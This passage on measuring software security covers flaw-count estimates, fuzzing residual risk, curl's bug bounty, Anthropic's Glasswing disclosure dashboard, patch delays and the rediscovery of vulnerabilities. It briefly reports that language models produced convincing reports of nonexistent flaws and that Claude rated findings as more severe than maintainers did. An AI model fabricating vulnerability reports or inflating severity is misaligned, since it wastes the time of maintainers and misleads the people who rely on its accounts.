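The last assumption, that all flaws are equally easy to find, is usually false. Suppose a product has 100 flaws, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each of two testers has a 60% chance of finding any easy flaw and a 20% chance of finding any hard one. On average, each tester finds 30 easy flaws and 10 hard ones, and they have 18 easy flaws and 2 hard ones in common. The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 20 = 80 flaws. The testers have found 60 between them, so they would expect 20 more, but 40 remain. Both testers tend to find the easy flaws, so their findings overlap more than they would if all flaws were equally easy to find, and the testers seem more thorough than they are.

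The estimate can also be too high. If A specialises in network code and B in encryption, they will find few of the same flaws. Unrecognised duplicates have the same effect. Chance also matters when the overlap is small. With 9 shared flaws instead of 12, the estimate in the first example would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

AI tools make it harder for people to produce independent findings. Stenberg observed in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that almost every report to curl now involves AI, and that the project often gets very detailed duplicates of a kind human authors would not produce. Two people who use the same model will tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones. A large overlap between their findings could therefore suggest that few flaws remain when the model just cannot detect the others. Duplicates are still useful data, and a bounty programme that closes them without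 recording which flaw they match loses its best chance of estimating how many flaws it has missed.

### Residual risk in automated testing

A fuzzer that has run for a week without a crash may have had nothing to find, or may have been about to find something. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, study the chance that a campaign that has found no errors would find one if it continued. They argue that a good upper bound is the chance that the next input makes the program do something new, such as run a piece of code that no earlier input reached. A first crash would be something new, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general.

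The standard estimate of this chance comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good:

chance that the next input shows new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far, and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has produced. We can see why the estimate works by setting aside one of the n inputs at random and treating it as the next one. It would show something new only if no other input had produced the same behaviour, which is true of f₁ of the n inputs.

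If a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and 50 behaviours have occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour is 50 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 200,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, the fuzzer would find a new behaviour about every 200 seconds, so it would be too early to stop. The number of behaviours that have occurred thousands of times doesn't affect the estimate.

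The formula assumes that the fuzzer draws its inputs in the same way throughout. Most modern fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which observe what code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and vary them. A behaviour that occurred once will then soon occur many times, so f₁ falls, while the new inputs also make it possible to reach code that was previously out of reach. Böhme and colleagues found that the simple estimators then substantially understate the risk, and they proposed others that allow for this. An engineer who relied on the simple estimators might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

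Even a correct estimate gives only the fuzzer's chance of finding a flaw, not an attacker's. Random testing will practically never trigger a flaw that needs one particular string of 16 characters, but an attacker who reads the code can trigger it on the first attempt. The estimate also covers only errors that the fuzzer can detect. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed the timing flaw in the STMicroelectronics chip, however long it ran.

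### When the count becomes the target

People who benefit from a higher or lower count have a reason to change it, even if the product's security stays the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

curl's bug bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, and earlier posts, gives unusually full figures. The rewards were about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. In the first five and a half years the project received 477 reports. About 15% described vulnerabilities, 19% described ordinary bugs, and 65% described neither. The worst reports did little damage, because the team could dismiss them within minutes.

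Language models then made it easy to write a long and convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, but fewer than 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Counting every report as a finding would have made 2025 look like the bounty's best year. Each report took three or four people at least half an hour to review, and sometimes much longer. At 1.5 person-hours a report, reviewers spend 10 person-hours per genuine vulnerability when 15% of reports are genuine, and 30 when 5% are.

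The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive for what Stenberg called "made up lies". By then the bounty had led to reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000, and he still considered it a success overall.

It is less clear that money was the problem. Invented reports largely disappeared after the bounty ended, and by April the share of genuine vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. But the number of reports rose to about twice the 2025 rate. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg mentioned 18 reports in one day, as many as curl used to get in two months. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no comparable flood in 2025. AI models also improved over the same months, and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they too were getting more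 and better reports. Better models probably explain much of the recovery in quality, and the end of the bounty may explain some of it.

Rewards that rise with severity also encourage testers to exaggerate. In a talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg complained that "every report is labeled critical". In the bounty's first five and a half years, his team rated three flaws as high and none as critical. He also asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

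Companies that sell testing tools gain from high numbers too. The email reporting the 45 findings to curl described them as "security vulnerabilities", and the maintainers agreed that five of them were. In another case, a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues. As of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026, the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

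A vendor, on the other hand, usually gains from a low number, and often decides which reports count. curl is also in this position, because it issues its own CVE records. Stenberg intends to turn down more reports about combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. He reasons, sensibly, that a CVE record for such a flaw creates work for many people and protects nobody. But the change will lower curl's count even if the code stays the same. The project has limited room to abuse this power, because a reporter can appeal within the CVE programme, which may issue the record itself, and because curl has assessed its less serious reports in public since 26 October 2026. A company that assesses reports in private can more easily reject inconvenient ones.

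### When a trend is informative

Counts are still useful if a programme holds effort, tools, scope and counting rules fixed, because d and k then stay roughly constant and a change in the count mostly reflects a change in N. HCSEC did something close to this in 2018, when it compared two successive major versions of the software for one of Huawei's 4G base stations. The later version was supposed to contain all of the company's improvements. HCSEC found some improvement but still a significant number of major defects, and NCSC learned more about Huawei's progress from this comparison than from the yearly total.

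Tools improve, so a programme can rarely hold them fixed for long, but it can run the new tool on the old version as well. Suppose last year's tool found 30 flaws in version 1, and this year's tool finds 45 in version 2 and 60 in version 1 as it originally shipped. Version 2 then has about a quarter fewer flaws of the kind this year's tool can detect, even though the rise from 30 to 45 seems to show a decline in quality. A programme can also measure detection by planting known flaws in the code.

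This comparison fails if the developers have already used the same tool to clean up version 2. The tool will then find little, even though flaws it can't detect may be as common as before. Small differences can also be due to chance. With an expected count of 30, random variation alone would often move the result by five or six, so a fall from 30 to 24 is weak evidence of a real change.

The share of each kind of flaw can be useful even when the total isn't. By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, and Stenberg estimated that 14 of them, or 17%, would probably not have occurred in a programming language that prevents memory errors. He used this to argue against rewriting curl in such a language. His argument doesn't depend on why the total was high, but it assumes that the people and tools searching curl's code are about as good at finding memory errors as they are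 at finding other flaws.

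## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Few programmes publish enough figures to show how many of the flaws they confirm are ever fixed. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, publishes such figures for part of its work. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models to search their own software for vulnerabilities. It also ran its models on open-source software, and it maintains a public dashboard for that work showing the number of findings at each stage up to the patch (a code change that fixes the flaw).

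### Anthropic's open-source figures

The models first produce candidates, which are findings that nobody has checked. Anthropic then reports them by one of two routes. On the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the project's maintainers. On the second, Anthropic sends the finding straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for unchecked findings. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November 2026 covers findings from the previous twelve months:

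| What Anthropic counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports sent directly, possibly with false positives | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

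The patches come to 1.7% of the candidates, but this percentage is weak evidence about maintainers, who have never seen most of the candidates. The largest loss comes earlier, at review. The outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the whole process. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports by that route. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says that many more are real but that it lacks the capacity to report them.

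Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, has followed these figures since the launch. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), he estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its pace until then. Between 22 May and 2 November, the dashboard gained about 14,900 candidates but only 3,500 reports, so the number of candidates that no maintainer had seen rose from about 21,400 to 32,900. At that pace of reporting, Anthropic would need more than four years to report them all, although many will probably turn out to be duplicates or false alarms that need no report.

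### What "confirmed" includes

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. If that rate held for all 37,966 candidates, about 35,800 would be real. But the firms did not review a random sample. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, and these may also have the clearest evidence, such as a crash that anyone can reproduce. If the firms confirmed only 60% of the 31,590 candidates they have not reviewed, the total number of real findings would be about 25,000. Anthropic could estimate the overall rate with little extra work by asking the firms to review a few hundred candidates picked at random.

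Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), makes a narrower extrapolation. Reviewers agreed that 62.4% of 1,752 findings were of high or critical severity, and Anthropic applied this rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated that way, which gives nearly 3,900. This is safer because the model had given the reviewed and unreviewed findings the same rating, but it still assumes that the reviewers did not see the stronger findings first.

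"Confirmed" also covers findings that may never lead to a new fix. Anthropic includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Including them is reasonable for measuring how often the model is right, since the firms can't know what a maintainer will decide, but it makes the rate a poor guide to the number of vulnerabilities. Of the vulnerabilities Anthropic's scanner flagged in curl, 91% pointed to a real problem, close to Anthropic's rate, but the maintainers accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities. curl is a single project with strict criteria, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

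Maintainers also rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings for findings that both had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

### Why the patched share misleads

In May maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. The share doubled, but maintainers may not have become faster. Each new report enters the total at once, while its fix can come only weeks or months later. A programme that sends out reports ever faster will therefore have a low patched share even if maintainers eventually fix nearly everything.

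Suppose that a programme sends 100 reports in January and doubles the number each month. Maintainers always work at the same speed: they fix 10% of reports by the end of the month in which they arrive, 30% by the end of the next month, 50% a month after that, and 60% after three months. By the end of April the records look like this:

| Month of report | Reports | Fixed in the same month | After one month | After two months | After three months |
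|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| February | 200 | 20 | 60 | 100 | |
| March | 400 | 40 | 120 | | |
| April | 800 | 80 | | | |

The latest figures in each row add up to 60 + 100 + 120 + 80 = 360 fixes for 1,500 reports, or 24%. But maintainers fixed 60% of the January reports within three months. If the programme sent no more reports after April and maintainers kept working at the same pace, the overall share fixed would rise to 60% by July.

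Each row of the table is a cohort, a group of reports from the same month, so reading down a column compares cohorts of the same age. This also shows real changes that don't appear in the overall share. Suppose the maintainers had been overloaded and had fixed only 80 of the March reports by the end of April, instead of 120. The column for one month would then read 30%, 30%, 20%, a clear warning of the slowdown, but the overall share would be 320 of 1,500, or 21%, the same as at the end of March.

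Anthropic has not published its figures in this form, but the totals limit how many of the earliest reports could have been patched. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports that maintainers had received by 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share is probably lower, because some of the patches must be for later reports, though it could be a little higher if Anthropic has since withdrawn many of the early ones. The large number of new reports therefore explains part of the low patched share, but most of the early reports still had no known patch long after the usual 90 days.

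An average repair time can also mislead, because it leaves out bugs that haven't been patched. Anthropic stated in May that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs they had received. Those 75 were probably the easiest to fix or had the most active maintainers.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the total number of reports also fell between October and November because the company found many duplicates among its own reports and stopped counting them. It had put the number of direct reports at nearly 5,000 in early October, against 3,225 in November. With 5,000 direct reports in the total, the same 629 patches would have come to 9% instead of 12%. Removing the duplicates was the right correction, but it raised the patched share without any new patches.

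### The dispute over the missing patches

The low number of patches drew criticism soon after Anthropic published its first figures. In a June blog post, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it odd that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. He suspected "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

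Anthropic had given three reasons for the low count of patches in its May update. Most reports were still inside the 90 days that its policy allowed before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches itself and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down. The first reason was a good explanation in May, when the oldest reports were a few months old, but it can't explain why so many of the same reports lacked a patch in November. The other two still apply, although an outsider can't tell how much each contributes.

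Schneier's second complaint was harder to answer, because Anthropic keeps most details secret until maintainers have had time to act. Its partial answer is a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first the entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. A match shows that Anthropic did not rewrite the finding after listing the hash, but not that the flaw was serious or that anyone has fixed it.

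Anthropic did not update the ledger for its first three months. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, noted in July that the ledger still had the 1,611 entries it started with in May, although more than 150 findings had passed their publication deadline. It then grew to 2,736 entries by early September and 7,349 by November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries, or 28% of the total, so much of the growth did not come from new flaws.

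He also counted 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The two sources list almost the same number of reports (5,083 and 5,087), so missing reports don't explain the gap. Part of it may come from Anthropic's practice of waiting about 45 days after a patch before publishing details. But the dashboard already showed 421 patches by early September, and the waiting period for those had ended before November. Anthropic may have granted extensions, or may not have updated the ledger. Until it reconciles the two sources, outsiders can check only about a third of the patches it claims.

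Anthropic has since shortened the time it gives maintainers. For reports from 1 January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. After that, the company aims to publish the details even if no patch exists. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026), the company argued that other models are increasingly likely to find the same bugs. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for vulnerabilities in widely used software, will also move from 90 days to 30, in two steps ending in January 2028.

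The ledger already shows such rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard counts only patches that followed a report, but the report may not have prompted the patch if somebody else had reported the flaw first. The shorter deadline will give attackers less time to find an unpatched flaw, but more flaws may become public before anyone has fixed them. At the moment the company is less strict than its new policy suggests, and has given maintainers 30 extra days for serious bugs that had already passed the 90-day limit.

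### Developers who fix their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a much easier task than the open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model. Because Mozilla's engineers were searching their own code, they could decide for themselves which findings mattered and did not have to wait for an outside firm to write a report or for a volunteer to have time.

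Anthropic gives the same explanation for its product Claude Security, which scans companies' own code and suggests repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times the number that open-source maintainers had patched by then.

Neither figure is a fix rate, however. Mozilla's 271 is the number of flaws it fixed, and Anthropic's update does not give the number of findings that Mozilla rejected or postponed. When a programme announces only the flaws it has "found and fixed", it appears to have fixed everything it found.

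The figures for all Glasswing partners suggest that owning the code is not enough to get flaws fixed. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that developers had released just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 vulnerabilities in the combined total. One patch can close several flaws, so the share of flaws fixed may be higher than 7%. But these partners include large companies with paid security staff, and they had at least two months after the last of the 129,000 findings to release patches.

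The partner data came from only 33 organisations. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects "the true impact" to be at least five times higher. That estimate, which is of findings rather than impact, assumes that partners who did not answer the survey found about as much as those who did, but partners that found little have less reason to answer.

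### Fixes that are incomplete or cause new faults

A patch can also fail to remove the flaw. Suppose that the makers of the router in the earlier example block the web request that skips the login page by rejecting any address that contains "/admin". An attacker then requests "/ADMIN", which the filter doesn't block but the router treats as the same page. A second tester reports this, and the company ships a second patch. The annual report now lists two findings and two fixes for one underlying mistake, and attackers who used capital letters could still skip the login page for months after the first fix.

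*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Frank Li and Vern Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the security fixes failed to remove the whole vulnerability, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. At the same rates, about 44 of the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard would be incomplete and about 30 would have caused new problems. The real rates may be higher, because an incomplete fix goes unrecorded until somebody notices it, and tired maintainers with a long queue of reports may make more mistakes than maintainers did in 2017.

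Attackers look for incomplete fixes, so the 7% figure understates how much they matter. Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero reviewed the 18 zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers use before a fix exists) that came to light in the first half of 2022. At least nine were variants of vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. In some cases the developer had blocked one way of reaching the flaw and left another open. These cases suggest that a patch can lead an attacker to a neighbouring flaw. They don't show what share of all patches fail, because Stone started from successful attacks.

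### Patches written by AI

If human labour is the bottleneck, AI models could also write the patches, and many already do. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, an open-source developer, describing maintainers who face a "seemingly unending deluge" of AI-assisted reports and rely on similar tools to develop the fixes. Anthropic's policy is to include a candidate patch with its reports where it can and to offer to work with the maintainer on a "production-quality fix", which implies that the candidate patch may not meet that standard.

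The best-known public test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the seven teams' systems together found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted and patched 43 (80%). The judging relied largely on automatic checks that the input triggering the flaw no longer worked and that the program still passed its normal tests.

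A patch can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose a program reads an image 70,000 pixels wide and 70,000 high, at one byte per pixel. The image needs 4.9 billion bytes of memory, but the program stores the size in a 32-bit number, whose maximum is about 4.3 billion. The number wraps around to about 605 million, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it. A model might patch this by rejecting any image more than 65,535 pixels wide. The test image no longer causes a crash, and every ordinary image still opens. But an image 50,000 pixels wide and 100,000 high is within the width limit, needs 5 billion bytes, and triggers the same flaw. A correct patch would check the total size before reserving the memory.

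To catch mistakes like this, somebody has to look for variants of the original attack, for example by running a fuzzer on the patched program or asking a second tester to get around the repair. Maintainers are short of the skilled labour this takes. Anthropic's figure of 2,100 vulnerabilities patched with Claude Security comes without any such check, so the number that stayed fixed is unknown.

### The delay before users install a fix

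A patch to an open-source library usually reaches users in several steps. The maintainers add the change to the code and publish a new release, other developers build that release into their own products, and users update those products. Anthropic warns that its count of patches does not guarantee that users have widely installed them. It also defines a patch in two slightly different ways. The definition on the dashboard refers to fixes that maintainers have released, while the one in the glossary is only that a patch "has landed", which could mean that the change is in the code but not in a release.

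A fix can be public for months before it is released. In February 2026, Joe (2026), a contributor to a security mailing list, looked up the fixes for some of the first flaws that Anthropic had made public. The fix for cgif, a library for making GIF images, had been released. The corrected code for Ghostscript, a widely used program for printing and displaying documents, was public, but the latest release was from the previous September. Ordinary users could not yet install the fix, but an attacker could read the change and work out the flaw.

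Attackers can now quickly turn a newly published patch into a working attack. The head of the security company Miggo told SC Media that one of his researchers had done so in 60 minutes with $10 of computing. Miggo sells a product that protects systems before they are patched, so he has a commercial interest in the claim, but the experiment is cheap enough for others to repeat.

Reported times to install fixes vary widely, mostly because studies measure them differently. SC Media's *Most organizations that miss 24-hour patch window report breaches* describes a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 900 organisations, sponsored by Miggo, in which 9% claimed to fix serious vulnerabilities within 24 hours and another 74% within one to seven days. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches found much slower patching of known exploited vulnerabilities, which are those listed by the US Cybersecurity and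 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with evidence of use in a real attack. The median time to patch one rose from 32 days to 43, and even the best organisations fixed only 30 to 40% of cases in the first week, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers* (2026). The survey respondents may have described their policy or their quickest repairs rather than their usual ones.

Help Net Security's *94% of firms say pentesting is essential* (2025) reports data from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. About 85% of Cobalt's findings were still open after one month, 60% after a year, and 45% after five years. The article also gives a median resolution time of 67 days. This figure can cover only resolved findings, because if 60% are still open after a year, the median for all findings must be longer than a year.

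A count of the flaws open on a single day has the opposite bias. The security company Detectify found that 86% of the serious flaws open on its US customers' internet-facing systems were more than 90 days old, as were 97% in the Nordic countries. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) explains that a few old problems can dominate such a count. The percentage can therefore be high even when most flaws are fixed promptly. A firm that gets 100 new flaws a month might fix 95 of them within a day and never fix the other five. After two years, about 85% of its open flaws would be more than 90 days old.

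Detectify's figures by sector avoid this problem because they cover the 90 days after the scanner first detected each flaw. Consumer goods companies resolved 46% of serious flaws in that time, technology companies 37%, and public bodies 8%. Detectify's head, Rickard Carlsson, blames old equipment, slow procurement and systems that are hard to switch off. Some delays are deliberate. Infosecurity Magazine's *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* reports on a survey of 1,300 security leaders commissioned by the software company Chainguard. Of those at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, 66% said they at least sometimes knowingly leave serious vulnerabilities unpatched. Nearly half of the larger companies said patching was too disruptive.

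Since organisations can't install everything at once, the order matters. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 tells US federal agencies to set priorities by risk. As Garrity summarises it, agencies should patch within as little as three days when there are signs such as these:

- attackers are already using the vulnerability;
- they can automate the attack;
- a successful attack would give them a high degree of control;
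- the affected system is open to the internet.

Three days is much shorter than the 43-day median in Verizon's data, so few organisations could meet such a deadline for every patch. The directive makes the deadline more feasible by applying it only to the most dangerous cases. An agency that follows the directive may install fewer patches in a given week than one that starts with the easiest, so it would look worse in a simple count of installed fixes.

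## Whether fixing flaws reduces attacks

A fix may prevent no attacks even if every user installs it, because attackers might never have found the flaw or, as in the router example, might have had no use for it. A fix can also cause attacks on users who have not yet installed it.

### The expected benefit of one fix

The expected benefit of reporting and fixing a flaw is roughly

(p − q) × L

where

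- p is the chance that attackers exploit the flaw (use it in a real attack) if the programme never reports it;
- q is the chance that they exploit it after disclosure, when a fix exists but some users have not installed it;
- L is the average loss when attackers exploit such a flaw.

If a programme leads to 1,000 fixes, with p = 1% and q = 0.3%, attackers exploit about three of the flaws instead of about ten, so the programme averts about seven exploited flaws. At an average loss of $2 million per exploited flaw, the benefit is $14 million, or $14,000 per fix. But if p were 0.3% and q were 1%, the same fixes would lead to about seven more exploited flaws than if nobody had reported anything.

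The formula simplifies by using the same L in both cases. Attackers who find a flaw in secret can use it against everyone, but after disclosure they can use it only against people who are slow to update.

Nobody can observe p once a developer has fixed the flaw, so researchers have instead studied how often people rediscover flaws and whether finding flaws noticeably reduces the number that remain (depletion). If rediscovery is rare, p is low. If there is little depletion, attackers can easily find another flaw when one is fixed.

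### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

The debate began in 2004 with Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He imagined a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting it leads to a cost C_pub, from attacks on users who have not yet installed the fix. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the flaw too, which has probability p_r. In that case there is a cost C_priv from secret attacks, followed by C_pub once the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting lowers the expected cost only if

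p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, reporting is worthwhile only if p_r is above 80%. This is the same comparison as p × L against q × L, except that Rescorla allowed the losses to differ and treated attacks after disclosure as certain.

To estimate p_r, he used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, the NIST database that later became the NVD. If people were depleting the flaws in a program, reports about any one version should become rarer as it ages. He tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had 307 recorded vulnerabilities in total, and found no significant decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. He reasoned that without depletion the supply of flaws is practically unlimited, so the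 chance that an attacker finds any particular one is close to zero and reporting it only does harm. He accepted that the chance was not exactly zero, since people do sometimes rediscover flaws.

Rescorla also considered a case more favourable to disclosure. He pooled all 1,391 usable records, despite a bias that exaggerates depletion, and estimated the half-life of a flaw at about 2.5 years. But even if attackers eventually find every flaw, reporting one now brings the cost forward. If society discounts future losses by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by attackers costs at least 12% more than discovery by honest researchers. At a discount rate of 12%, the threshold is 52%. He thought even the lower threshold was unlikely to be met.

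The main weakness is that he could not measure how hard people were searching. If more people examined a program as it aged, a steady flow of reports could hide a fall in the number of flaws left to find. The total number of reports across all software was fairly stable from 1999 to 2003, but that total depends on how many flaws were left as well as how hard people searched. The samples were also small, so the lack of a significant trend is only weak evidence that there was no trend.

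Rescorla's estimate of p_r also assumes that people find flaws in random order. On a mailing list in June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that in his experience different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that had not been studied enough. His conclusion also depends on how fast users install fixes. He expected automatic updates, which are now far more common than in 2004, to lower C_pub and make disclosure more attractive.

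### The reply from OpenBSD

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for rediscovery directly. In its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, Microsoft credited more than one independent finder for just under 8% of vulnerabilities. This was only 14 cases, but enough to cast doubt on a probability of rediscovery (p_r) close to zero.

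A year later, Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tested for depletion with better data. They chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. ICAT often failed to list the older versions that a flaw affected, so they searched the source code's history to work out when each flaw had entered the code. They found 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 of which were already present in the first version they studied.

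Reports of these 87 older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the flaws in the original version, which would leave roughly 40. But the number remaining fell slowly. Half of the older flaws found during the study took at least 2.6 years to come to light.

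Ozment and Schechter could not measure effort either, so the fall could mean that fewer people were searching. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found some support for this explanation in Mozilla's products, where the number of people contributing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Having more contributors may have led to more fixes, although more people may also have been needed because there were more flaws to fix.

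The choice of OpenBSD also limits the result, which may apply only to developers who take similar care. Ozment and Schechter reasoned that if even this system showed no decline, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either, but they did find a decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

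### Why estimates of rediscovery differ

Two studies from 2017 seem to disagree about how often people rediscover flaws. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for zero-day vulnerabilities, collected between 2002 and 2016. The data came from an anonymous group that had supplied exploits to governments, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*.

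Ablon and Bogart checked which of the flaws had since become public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. CyberScoop reports their figures as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years, much less than the roughly 17 years that a constant loss of 5.7% a year would give. This may be because a stockpile contains many old flaws that have already proved hard to find, while the 6.9 years are counted from the day of discovery.

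The RAND study's main weakness is that it counts a flaw as rediscovered only when it becomes public. Its figures would miss adversaries who find the same flaw and keep it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of stockpiling worry more about these cases than about public rediscovery. RAND's dataset is also small and may not be typical.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. Overall, 12.7% were rediscovered, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers lowered their estimates after discovering that many of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records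 were automatic reports from Google's own fuzzing system or repeat reports from the same person.

Even the corrected rate is hard to apply to attackers, because the records include only people who reported flaws to the developer. The rate also leaves out anyone who would have found a flaw later, because reports stop once the developer fixes it. Herr and colleagues mention one case involving government attackers. When a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the NSA, one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak had already been discovered in use by someone else. That is a rate of 20%, but five flaws are too few for a reliable estimate, and they advise scepticism.

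Both studies could be right, because they cover different kinds of flaws. People who sell exploits have a reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find. Bounty hunters often search the same popular product with similar tools, so they frequently find the same easy flaw within days of each other. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came in the first month after the original report. Most evaluation programmes probably report flaws more like those in Herr and colleagues' data.

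However, neither rate is an estimate of p, because neither study measured what share of second finders are attackers who would use the flaw. If 12.7% of flaws have a second finder, and one in ten of those finders is such an attacker (an invented figure), p is about 1.3%.

### Chromium and Firefox

In a later study with much more data, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. They removed repeat reports by the same person and compared stable releases, which the public uses, with development releases, which mostly testers use.

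| | Chromium stable | Chromium development | Firefox stable | Firefox development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside reporters | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Flaws that someone rediscovered | 8.6% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
| Average days to fix | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

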